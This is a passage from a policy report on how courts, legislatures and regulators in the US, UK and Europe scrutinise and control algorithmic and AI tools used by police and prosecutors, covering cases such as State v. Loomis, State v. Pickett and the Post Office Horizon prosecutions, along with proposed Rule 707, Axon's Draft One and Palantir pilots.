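Eric Loomis pleaded guilty too. Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, said he had driven the car in a 2013 drive-by shooting. He denied that, but admitted fleeing from police and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison.

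Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge his COMPAS scores because the company treated its formula as a trade secret. Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected this argument in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he had seen the scores and could check the inputs, which were his own answers and public records of his criminal history. It also accepted that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

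The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required sentencing reports to warn judges that the company hasn't disclosed how it weighs the factors, and that some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk.

Checking the inputs can catch errors that could change a score, such as a wrong date of birth or someone else's conviction, but it can't reveal a bad formula. Los Angeles's LASER list gave heavy weight to police contacts, but someone who had only their own score and an accurate record of their arrests could not have discovered this without seeing the points system.

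### The same DNA program in two states

Courts in New Jersey and New York have reached opposite results on access to the source code of the DNA program TrueAllele.

The New Jersey case, *State v. Pickett* (2021), arose from a fatal shooting in Jersey City. TrueAllele's results linked Corey Pickett to items that police had recovered, and his lawyers wanted an expert to examine the code before a judge ruled on whether the method was reliable. Cybergenetics, which makes the program, offered to let the expert read the code on a screen and take handwritten notes, but the expert would have to accept liability of $1 million if the code leaked.

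The company had some good arguments for withholding the code. A competitor could profit from it, and it was about 170,000 lines long, which its developer said would take one person years to read. Testing a program on known samples is also a more direct way to find out whether it works than reading its code.

The appeals court nevertheless ordered access to the code, under a protective order that would keep it confidential. It reasoned that a sound scientific method can still be badly programmed, so a judge can't assess the method's use in a case without considering the software. Under Pickett, a defendant has to show a particular need for the code, and the judge considers how specific the request is and how well a protective order can protect the company.

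In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld John Wakefield's murder conviction although his lawyers had never seen TrueAllele's code. New York judges ask whether scientists in the field generally accept a method, and the court found that the validation studies were enough evidence of this. Wakefield also argued that the program was in effect a witness against him that he had a right to confront. The court answered that the witness was the program's developer, Mark Perlin, and that the defence had cross-examined him. Judge Jenny Rivera, who agreed only with the outcome, objected to accepting the program without an independent review of its code.

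Pickett's argument is stronger, because validation can miss faults that a code review finds, as happened with New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool.

Source code would help the defence much less with an AI assistant. A language model's behaviour comes mainly from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can read those to find out why it described a witness's hair as brown. The defence would learn more from records of what the assistant received and wrote, and from being able to run it again.

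### A face match that was only a lead

*State v. Arteaga* (2023) is the ruling most relevant to AI assistants, because prosecutors did not plan to use the software's output at trial. After an armed robbery at a shop in West New York, New Jersey, police sent an image from the security video for a face recognition search. An analyst in New York City's police department named Francisco Arteaga as a possible match, and witnesses then picked his photograph.

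Arteaga's lawyers asked for the software's error rates, the image that police had submitted and any edits to it, the other candidates the software returned, and the analyst's qualifications, among other things. Prosecutors considered the match only a lead and relied on the witnesses for evidence. The appeals court sided with Arteaga. It reasoned that because the search had made him a suspect, its reliability bore directly on whether police had the right man.

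Prosecutors can fairly compare a lead from software to an anonymous tip, which police may follow up without establishing who sent it. But in Robert Williams's case, the face search made the later line-up look like stronger evidence than it was, which a tip doesn't usually do. Courts can also order prosecutors to identify a human informant who matters enough to the defence.

The ruling applies only in New Jersey, and it helps only defendants whose lawyers know that police ran a search. Arteaga's lawyers knew, so they could ask for the search records.

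### The presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is some evidence that it wasn't. If the defence produces such evidence, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable. A 1984 law required prosecutors to prove this every time, but Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999 because it was burdensome and often pointless.

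The Post Office's Horizon accounting system, supplied by Fujitsu, showed shortfalls in branch accounts that did not exist. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post office branches, mostly in prosecutions that the Post Office brought itself. One of them was Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon's faults and argued that she couldn't have a fair trial without it. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and a judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

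The presumption was one of several causes. Many defendants pleaded guilty to lesser charges, and the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's, mainly because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems. The presumption made that failure far more damaging, because defendants needed evidence of a fault before the prosecution had to prove that Horizon was working properly, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence.

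Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024 but left the presumption in place. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it, and proposed that any change exclude routine material such as text messages and digital photographs. That exception is sensible, since a defendant could otherwise demand proof that every phone in a case was working. Calder and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the criminal justice system still needed clear guidance on assessing AI output. They also cited a report in which the criminal justice inspectorates called for measures to reduce the risks of AI when police and prosecutors build cases.

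The presumption that a computer was working correctly is a poor fit for language models. Horizon had bugs, which an engineer could in principle find and log. A language model can invent a detail in a witness statement without malfunctioning, so there may be no error log for the defence to request. Proof that the software was working normally would do little to show that the statement was true. Prosecutors would need to show how often the tool is right on similar material.

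### Proposed Rule 707

In American federal courts, Rule 702 requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. But an officer who presents a program's output might not be testifying as an expert. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an article abstract in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents an officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

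Proposed Rule 707 would fill this gap. The version that went out for public comment in August 2025 applied the Rule 702 standards to "machine-generated" evidence presented without an expert. Most people who commented thought that phrase too broad. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out a revised draft, which covers the output of artificial intelligence if it would count as expert testimony coming from a person. Its main terms are:

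- The side offering the output must show that it will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods that the system applied reliably to the case.
- That side ordinarily needs an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In "exceptional circumstances" a judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.
- The other side must get reasonable notice.

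A note to the draft suggests that judges consider, among other things, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether someone can reproduce the output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result, though an expert may overcome this by showing a low error rate. That would make validation studies nearly essential for language models.

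The proposed rule is a long way from taking effect. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing it in 2025. According to the article, the department thought that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed a speculative problem. Other commenters, including the ACLU, told the committee that the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. Some critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

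In May 2026 the committee decided not to put the revised draft out for comment until technology experts had looked at it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

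Bellin would instead use the rule against hearsay, which restricts second-hand statements because nobody can cross-examine the person who made them. Furman's committee thought that rule probably doesn't apply, since cross-examination is the remedy for hearsay and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

Even if Rule 707 took effect, it would not cover a tool used only to find leads, because it applies to evidence offered at trial. If an assistant flags a jail call and the prosecutor plays the call to the jury, the evidence is the recording, and the prosecutor need not show that the assistant was reliable. The federal rules of evidence also mostly don't apply to arrest warrants or sentencing, so a state version of Rule 707 with the same limits would not have helped Williams or Loomis.

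### What it takes to reconstruct an answer

Suppose Dean's lawyer does learn that an assistant named him as a suspect. To find out how that happened, an expert would need several records:

- **The prompt.** This includes the detective's exact words, earlier questions in the same conversation and any built-in instructions from the vendor. "Who might have done this?" and "What links Dean to this?" are very different questions.
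- **The sources.** The expert needs to know which files the assistant could search and which passages it passed to the model. If a witness cleared Dean and that interview isn't among the passages, the search failed. If it is, the model ignored it.
- **The model version and settings.** Otherwise the expert may test a newer model that no longer makes the mistake.
- **The output, drafts and edits.** These show what the assistant wrote and what the officer changed.

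Even with all of this, running the prompt again may not give the same answer, so the saved original is essential. Repeated runs can still show whether that answer was typical. If the assistant names Dean in 19 of 20 runs, its answer at least doesn't depend on luck. If it names him in only two, the police either happened to get an unusual answer or kept asking until they did.

The defence needs to see every prompt, not just the one behind the answer in the file, because the detective may have kept asking until the assistant named the suspect. If the assistant has a 10 percent chance of naming him each time, a detective who asks ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting his name at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Someone who saw only the answer that named him would think the assistant had done so on the first try.

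### Draft One's disappearing drafts

A product's design can determine what the defence can see. A police report is often the only official account of an incident (ACLU, 2024), so it matters whether the officer or the software wrote each part. In July 2025 the EFF reported that this was almost impossible to establish with Axon's report-writing software, Draft One, because it saved neither the first draft nor later versions.

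Axon deliberately designed Draft One not to save its original drafts. An Axon product manager said in a recorded discussion that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. A colleague compared the software to a word processor, since nobody expects officers to save every version of a report they type. The comparison has some merit for an officer's own revisions, but Draft One also generates text, and the software cannot testify about what it wrote.

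Some departments could not tell which reports involved AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told the EFF that they had no way to list these reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, used a keyword search to find more than 3,000 from about four months, because it required each report to mention Draft One. Axon had the information for at least one customer, a Colorado department, and eventually exported it.

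In its reply to an inquiry about the product, Axon says its safeguards make the use of AI visible at every stage. This is partly right, because the software logs when an officer requests a draft and signs a statement confirming a review, but these logs don't record what the AI wrote. A June 2025 document (Axon, 2025) also describes comparing AI drafts with final reports and storing an assessment of the changes. If such an assessment exists, a defence lawyer could reasonably ask for it.

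Axon has since changed its position on drafts, and its *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a feature, due for release in December 2025, that lets a department keep the original. The feature is off by default and available only in the United States, so a British force such as Essex cannot use it. The guide also describes a usage report covering every officer in a department, which addresses one of the EFF's complaints.

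The saved draft still won't always show which details came from the officer. Before the software writes the draft, officers can type or dictate extra details, which it works into the narrative. If an officer types that Dean reached for his waistband, that claim appears in the "original AI-generated draft" as if it came from the recording. The log shows that the officer added something, but the software doesn't keep the officer's words.

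A department can also set a minimum share of words, between 10 and 40 percent, that officers must change before submitting a report. Moving words around counts as a change, so meeting the minimum doesn't prove that the officer corrected anything. Comparing the original draft with the submitted report would show whether the officer did.

The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept report narratives produced with AI assistance, though it hoped to rely on them in the near future. In Santa Clara County, California, the district attorney suggested that each report disclose the use of Draft One. Police adoption has continued, and KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) describes a small but growing number of Michigan departments using AI for reports.

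### What California and Utah require

The Utah Legislature's SB 180, *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), took effect in May 2025. California's SB 524, now section 13663 of the California Penal Code, followed in January 2026 and goes further on records, as the table shows.

| Record | Draft One | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI helped write the report | Optional, and the officer can delete it | Required, naming the program | Required |
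| Officer's confirmation of review | Required | Required | Required |
| First AI draft | Kept if the department turns this on | Kept as long as the report | No requirement |
| Later edits | Not kept | No requirement | No requirement |
| Footage used | Logged | Logged | No requirement |
| Officer's typed or dictated additions | Logs that there were some, but not the words | No specific requirement | No requirement |
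| Model version | Not among the listed log entries | No specific requirement | No requirement |

California's rule on first drafts addresses a problem the EFF raised. An officer whose testimony contradicts the report could blame the AI for the passage in question, and without the draft nobody could show otherwise. Under the same law, a draft is not the officer's statement, so a defence lawyer can't treat the AI's wording as something the officer once said. The lawyer should still be able to ask why the officer changed it.

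Neither law does much to regulate assistants that search case files. California's covers software that drafts report narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, but not a tool that searches a suspect's phone and jail calls. Utah's applies more broadly, to any police record created partly by generative AI, which should include a case summary, but it requires only a notice and a certificate. If an assistant finds a lead and the detective writes the report unaided, neither law clearly requires anyone to mention the assistant.

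### The cost of disclosing every draft

Keeping drafts would take little storage. A 500-word draft takes up about three kilobytes as plain text, so a million of them would need about as much space as an hour or two of body-camera video. The serious objections are that keeping drafts would take people's time, reduce privacy and lead to arguments in court.

Reading the first drafts of AI-assisted reports would take little time. A case with 30 reports of 400 words each would add 12,000 words of drafts, or about an hour's reading, and software can highlight the changes. An investigation assistant produces much more text. If detectives ask it 500 questions and each search returns ten passages of 150 words, the passages alone come to 750,000 words, or more than 60 hours of reading. Many defence lawyers couldn't read all of that, and a prosecutor could hide an important answer in it.

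An earlier version of SB 524 would have required police to keep every draft, according to the California Legislature. The enacted version requires them to keep only the first, which is a reasonable compromise for reports. Comparing the first draft with the final one shows all the changes that survived, and the versions in between usually add little. The same rule would be a poor one for investigations, where an assistant may give a trivial first answer and not name a suspect until its fortieth.

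Prompts can also contain the names of informants and victims, or reveal a prosecutor's legal strategy, so someone has to review them before release. Officers might stop asking an assistant who else could have committed a crime if they expect the defence to read the answer. That would be a loss, but it is a weak argument for secrecy because prosecutors in England must already disclose material that might reasonably undermine their case or help the defence. This would often include an answer that names a plausible alternative suspect.

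Police could avoid most of the burden by keeping everything and disclosing it in stages. They could automatically hand over a list of the tools they used and what they used each one for, along with the first draft of any report, witness statement or warrant application. The defence could then request particular prompts and sources, with a judge settling disputes. The list takes the least work and is the most important part, because a lawyer who doesn't know that an assistant searched the jail calls won't ask what it found.

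## Who can stop a tool once police are using it

If disclosure lets a defence expert find a fault in a program, a judge can exclude its output in that case, but police can keep using the program in others. Only a police chief, council, budget holder, regulator, court or legislature can end or limit its use across all cases.

All the groups that can stop a police tool have done so, but usually late. Nine well-known programmes ran for a median of about seven years before someone ended them, mostly because of money, publicity or lawsuits. Accuracy was part of the stated reason for ending only one. AI assistants may be harder to stop, because police often get them as office software or as part of a larger contract, without anyone deciding to adopt a prediction tool.

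### How nine programmes ended

| Programme | Time in use | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago's risk list | 7 years, to 2019 | Federal grant ran out |
| LASER list, Los Angeles | 7 years, to 2018 | Public criticism, then an audit |
| PredPol, Los Angeles | 9 years, to 2020 | Cost, during the pandemic |
| PredPol, Santa Cruz | 6 years, to 2017 | New police chief, then a council ban in 2020 |
| Pasco County's list | 12 years, to 2023 | Lawsuit |
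| Gangs Matrix, London | 12 years, to 2024 | Complaints of racial bias and a lawsuit |
| ShotSpotter, Chicago | 6 years under its last contract, to 2024 | Mayor's election promise |
| SyRI, a Dutch fraud detection system | 6 years, to 2020 | Court ruling |
| Palantir pilot, East Midlands | 2 years, to 2026 | Lost funding and an assessment of its benefits |

The exception is ShotSpotter, which Chicago's mayor had called unreliable during his campaign. The Los Angeles police chief complained that LASER had failed to produce results, but that could be true even if the tool was accurate. The list also leaves out departments that let a subscription lapse without announcing it, and their reasons may have been different.

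Accuracy mattered more to the agencies that dropped Cybercheck, probably because it made specific claims that a detective could check within days, such as which house a router was in. When a patrol forecast is wrong, the officer sees only a quiet street, just as they would on a successful patrol.

Police chiefs can act fastest, by suspending a tool the same day, but they or their successors can bring it back. A council's ban lasts longer but covers only its own police. Santa Cruz's council, for example, could not have stopped the US Border Patrol from flagging drivers by their travel patterns, because that is a federal programme.

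Data protection regulators have tended to require changes to systems without shutting them down. Britain's regulator, the ICO, began investigating the Gangs Matrix in October 2017 after Amnesty International raised concerns. In November 2018 it gave the Metropolitan Police six months to make changes, according to the ICO's announcement, reposted by Dissent (2018). The police kept using the Matrix for about five more years.

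### The contract that London's mayor blocked

Budget holders can stop a tool before police start using it. The Met wanted to pay Palantir, the American data analysis company, about £25 million a year for two years to automate intelligence analysis in criminal investigations. In May 2026 the mayor's policing office, MOPAC, refused. The London Assembly's *Questions over “clear and serious breach” of procurement rules* (2026) reports that MOPAC said the Met had seriously considered only one supplier and had not shown value for money. The mayor also objected to spending public money on firms that act "contrary to London's values". Palantir is suing over the refusal.

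In *Unified Operational Analytics Procurement*, the Met's deputy commissioner, Jukes (2026), replied that the force had used a government-approved purchasing framework, where it found only one suitable product, and had discussed the plan with MOPAC for more than two months. He expected that an intelligence search that takes ten people about eight hours would take one person an hour, and that analysing a seized phone would take two hours instead of 48.

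Those figures measure speed, and the dispute was about procedure and money. Jukes lists the other concerns MOPAC had raised, including data protection, control of the data and dependence on one supplier, but none was about how often the software would miss a relevant message. MOPAC may have been right to block the contract, but other forces cannot learn from its decision whether the software works.

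Such a contract would also have become harder to end over time. Jukes projected savings of £75.5 million over two years, partly from removing or moving back-office staff. Once those people have gone, a force that finds a serious fault can't simply switch off the software and return to the old method. London Assembly member Marina Ahmad warned in a November report that dependence on AI could "de-skill" the Met (Jaffer, 2026, *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns*).

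### Two Palantir pilots

The Met already had a smaller Palantir pilot, which searches data about its own officers and staff for signs of misconduct. The Nerve reported that the contract originally ran from 1 February to 30 April 2026. The Met extended it by three months under its own delegated powers. MOPAC then allowed another 12 months while the force looks for a long-term supplier, according to Police Professional's *MOPAC grants MPS a 12-month extension to Palantir pilot*. The three-month trial could therefore last about 18 months, and it was still running in December.

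One reason to continue the pilot is that the Met says it has uncovered serious misconduct, and three officers have been arrested. But it also found 7,000 anomalies that Jukes says "may indicate error or manipulation", and nobody can calculate its precision without knowing how many were real.

British law requires a police force to assess the risks to people's data before any high-risk use of it. In the assessment for its Palantir pilot, the Met marked consultation with staff as "Considered and not required", although its own data protection officer had advised the opposite, according to Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot* (2026). A minister confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Metropolitan Police* (2026) that the Home Office doesn't review police forces' assessments, so it could not have noticed.

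Five East Midlands forces left a separate Palantir pilot, Project Nectar, in September 2026. The project joins up databases so officers can search and analyse them together. The regional unit in charge cited "funding streams" and an assessment of what the project would deliver, but wouldn't give details, according to *Revealed* (Amin, 2026). *Palantir policing pullback driven by funding as eastern pilot pushes on* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the Home Office had stopped paying for the project.

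One MP said the forces had "seen through the sales sheen of Palantir", but the unit had also lost its funding, which could have led it to drop even a good product. Publishing the assessment would show whether the product was good, and would help the seven forces in eastern England still using Project Nectar. Bedfordshire Police, which leads that group, has spent £3.6 million on it. Amin reports that internal documents describe plans to profile suspects and people "about to commit a criminal offence". Liberty Investigates' *UK police working with controversial tech giant Palantir on real-time surveillance network* describes the work as a pilot for a possible national rollout.

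Palantir says in one year its software helped Bedfordshire police find 1,000 women whose partners had been violent at home before, Koopman reports. The company also argues that Project Nectar only organises data the police already hold.

### Two courts that ruled on whole systems

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a similar argument in February 2023 and decided that combining data can intrude on people's privacy even if police collected each item lawfully. The case concerned laws in two states, Hesse and Hamburg, that let police link and analyse their databases automatically. Hesse had been using a Palantir system since 2017, thousands of times a year, while Hamburg had not yet used its power.

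The court reasoned that analysis can produce knowledge about a person that no single record contains. How serious the intrusion is depends on two things:

- **The data.** A search is more intrusive if it draws on more records, or on records about people who did nothing to attract police attention, such as witnesses and victims.
- **The method.** Looking up a known number plate is a mild intrusion. An open-ended search for patterns, a program that learns for itself or a score for how dangerous someone is would be much more serious.

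Lawmakers can therefore either allow analysis fairly freely but restrict the data and methods, or allow powerful analysis only when there are specific signs of a danger to something as important as a person's life. Both states had allowed powerful analysis to prevent crimes in general, without requiring such signs. The court struck down that part of Hamburg's law at once and gave Hesse until the end of September to replace its own. Hesse passed a new law that summer and kept the system.

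The ruling was about preventing crime, so it doesn't directly govern a detective who searches one suspect's phone after a burglary. But its reasoning is a useful guide to AI assistants. An assistant connected to every police database and allowed to look for anything suspicious is close to what the court forbade, while one confined to a single case file is less intrusive.

The Dutch case was about welfare, not policing. SyRI (short for "system risk indication") let government agencies combine up to 17 categories of data, including work, tax, debt and housing records. A risk model then flagged people for investigation for benefit or tax fraud. Agencies used SyRI in low-income neighbourhoods and didn't automatically tell people it had flagged them. Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued the state.

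In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but objected mainly to the system's secrecy. The government would not reveal the model or its risk indicators, arguing that people could use them to avoid detection, so the judges couldn't check the government's description of the system or rule out discrimination. The government did not appeal.

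The Hague ruling is almost the reverse of Wisconsin's ruling on COMPAS, where the judges also didn't know the formula but let courts continue to use the scores. In The Hague, the state had to justify the system and could not do so while keeping it secret. That approach is better suited to tools whose errors outsiders can't see, since otherwise the more secret a tool is, the less likely a court is to stop its use.

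Neither European court measured how often the system before it was wrong. A legislature can also limit a ruling's effect by passing a new law, as in Hesse. The Dutch parliament later passed a broader law on data sharing between agencies, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI".

### What the EU's AI Act bans

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime. Profiling means evaluating someone through automated processing of personal data. According to the Act's introduction, police may not rely solely on characteristics such as a person's nationality, number of children, debts or type of car.

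The ban does not apply to a system that helps a person assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if that person's assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. For example, police could not have software name Dean as a likely burglar because of his age, address and debts. But if a camera had filmed his van outside the warehouse, they could use software to help assess whether he was involved. According to European Commission guidelines, the ban also generally does not cover place-based forecasts, because they don't assess individuals.

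Because the ban uses the word "solely", a force could argue that it doesn't cover a risk list that also takes account of an officer's judgement. Several of the Los Angeles areas could have argued this when they accepted suggestions from officers. The ban will prevent less if regulators accept an officer's quick approval as a real assessment.

Police tools that are not banned can still fall into a "high-risk" category, which carries duties to test accuracy, keep logs and provide human oversight. The category covers tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence, profile people during investigations or assess the risk of offending using more than profiling alone. A tool that does only a narrow or preparatory task can be exempt, unless it profiles people. Transcribing a jail call would therefore probably be exempt, but comparing the credibility of two witnesses would not, even if the same assistant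 does both.

The Act mostly classifies a system by the purpose its supplier declares. It partly closes the large gap this would leave for general chatbots, because an organisation that puts a general system to a high-risk use can take on the supplier's duties. A European police force that used Copilot to weigh evidence might therefore become responsible for testing it, but nobody could enforce that duty without first learning of the use.

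The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, applied its duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these duties for police tools to 2 December 2027 at the latest, because technical standards were not ready. Under the original text, systems that public authorities were already using had until August 2030 to comply.

### Britain's national centre

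The AI Act does not cover British police, and Benali Hamdache, a Green member of the London Assembly, complains that Britain has no equivalent legal framework. A national centre, PoliceAI, has instead managed the testing and rollout of tools since June 2026. Jaffer puts its Home Office funding at £75 million over three years, less than the £115 million announced for the programme.

Central testing would spare forces from repeating the same trials. But the centre is also supposed to speed up adoption, so a bad test result would make its targets harder to meet. The inspectors general in Chicago and Los Angeles had no such conflict. An independent body could check the centre's tests, or the centre could publish them in enough detail for others to check.

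### How assistants get past the controls

Santa Cruz could ban predictive policing because it was a recognisable product the city had bought for one purpose. An assistant such as Copilot can come with the office software a force already uses, and a supplier can add AI search to an old records system in an update. In either case, the council or budget holder may never get to decide whether the force should have the new tool.

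One contract can also cover very different uses. The Met described its blocked Palantir contract mainly as a way to automate back-office work, but Jukes also wrote that it would help "identify high harm individuals and locations", which sounds much like a risk list and a patrol forecast. Laws written for one function, such as California's SB 524 on report drafting, don't cover the others.

Officers also use tools that nobody has approved. Police1's *Shadow AI risks in policing* (2026) warns about officers using public AI tools outside formal oversight, though a software company, Veritone, sponsored the article. The best-documented case involves Auror, a platform where shops share reports and camera footage of shoplifting. Although Auror isn't a chatbot, it spread through the Met much as one might.

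Between March 2023 and September 2024, Met officers and staff opened about 500 Auror accounts and actively used 375. From January 2024 they uploaded personal information about 179 people, three of them under 18, according to Muncaster (2026) in *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak*. Auror's image matching helps link people to incidents. Heaton (2026) writes in *Free to use, never approved* that retailers had encouraged officers to join and that police accounts were free. Budget holders therefore had no purchase to block.

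The Met had relied on policy reminders and training to prevent this. The ICO thought that staff often don't notice such measures and that the force also needed technical controls. In September 2026, most Met officers had still not completed their mandatory data protection course, according to Enfield Dispatch's *Most Met Police officers yet to complete 'mandatory' training on data protection* (2026). Blocking unapproved websites on police computers would be more reliable, though it wouldn't stop an officer from using a personal phone.

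Auror may be a useful tool, and the Met reintroduced it in January 2026 with a proper assessment and contract. The ICO still took action in October because the force had not shown that it could catch another unapproved platform.

Controls would be harder to avoid if they applied to tasks instead of products. A council could require police to get its approval before using any software to rank people by risk, including a chatbot they already have. The force would need to log what officers ask their assistants to do, and these logs would also help the defence.

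### Which safeguards have caught a failure

Public registers have the weakest record. Anna Cardoso of the campaign group Liberty told the London Assembly that all 43 forces in England and Wales signed up in 2023 to a national standard for publishing details of their algorithms, but that very few have used it. The register did not reveal the Met's use of Auror or West Midlands Police's use of Copilot. The EU's register will be similarly limited, because police entries go in a section closed to the public.

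Without a working register, outsiders rely on freedom of information requests. In March 2026 the ICO ordered the Met to improve its handling of these requests for the second time in two years, according to its *Metropolitan Police Service* (2026). A request also has to be worded to cover the relevant documents. Someone asked Merseyside Police about its use of Palantir's services and didn't receive a draft risk assessment for a proposal the force had abandoned. The ICO (2025) decided that the document fell outside the request.

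Impact assessments have done somewhat better, mainly by informing people outside the police. Reporters learned from Bedfordshire's assessment of Project Nectar that the system covered data on race, political opinions and sex life. The Met's assessment of its staff pilot revealed the disagreement over consultation. Neither assessment stopped its project. A more basic weakness is that police can start using a tool before assessing it. Met officers had used the Auror platform for 18 months before the force carried out an assessment.

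Purchase rules stopped the Met's £50 million contract, but over a flaw in the buying process. Contract terms could do more. The Met had planned to buy one year with an option for a second, so it would have had to decide again after 12 months. That decision would be much better informed if the contract required the supplier to report how many items the tool missed and how many false ones it produced, measured on the force's own test cases. The terms need careful wording. New York's formula for ShotSpotter, for example, rewarded false alarms.

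Incident reporting has the best record of catching problems, although the evidence is thin. Two internal security reports revealed the use of Auror. In one, an officer had uploaded the full names of suspects recognised in a shop's footage. But Heaton writes that the ICO learned about it only because the Met's data protection officer happened to mention it in a conversation about something else. If police had to report serious incidents to an outside body, that body would not have to rely on chance to learn of them.

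Reports are also useless if they go to someone who can't fix the problem. In October 2024 the Home Office introduced a new border watch list system, and inaccurate records led officers to wrongly detain people for extra checks. In the first ten days staff sent 87 requests for corrections to a team that no longer had the power to make them, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026). Managers had also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the record that needed correcting. The Home Office took a year to set up even a temporary reporting system.
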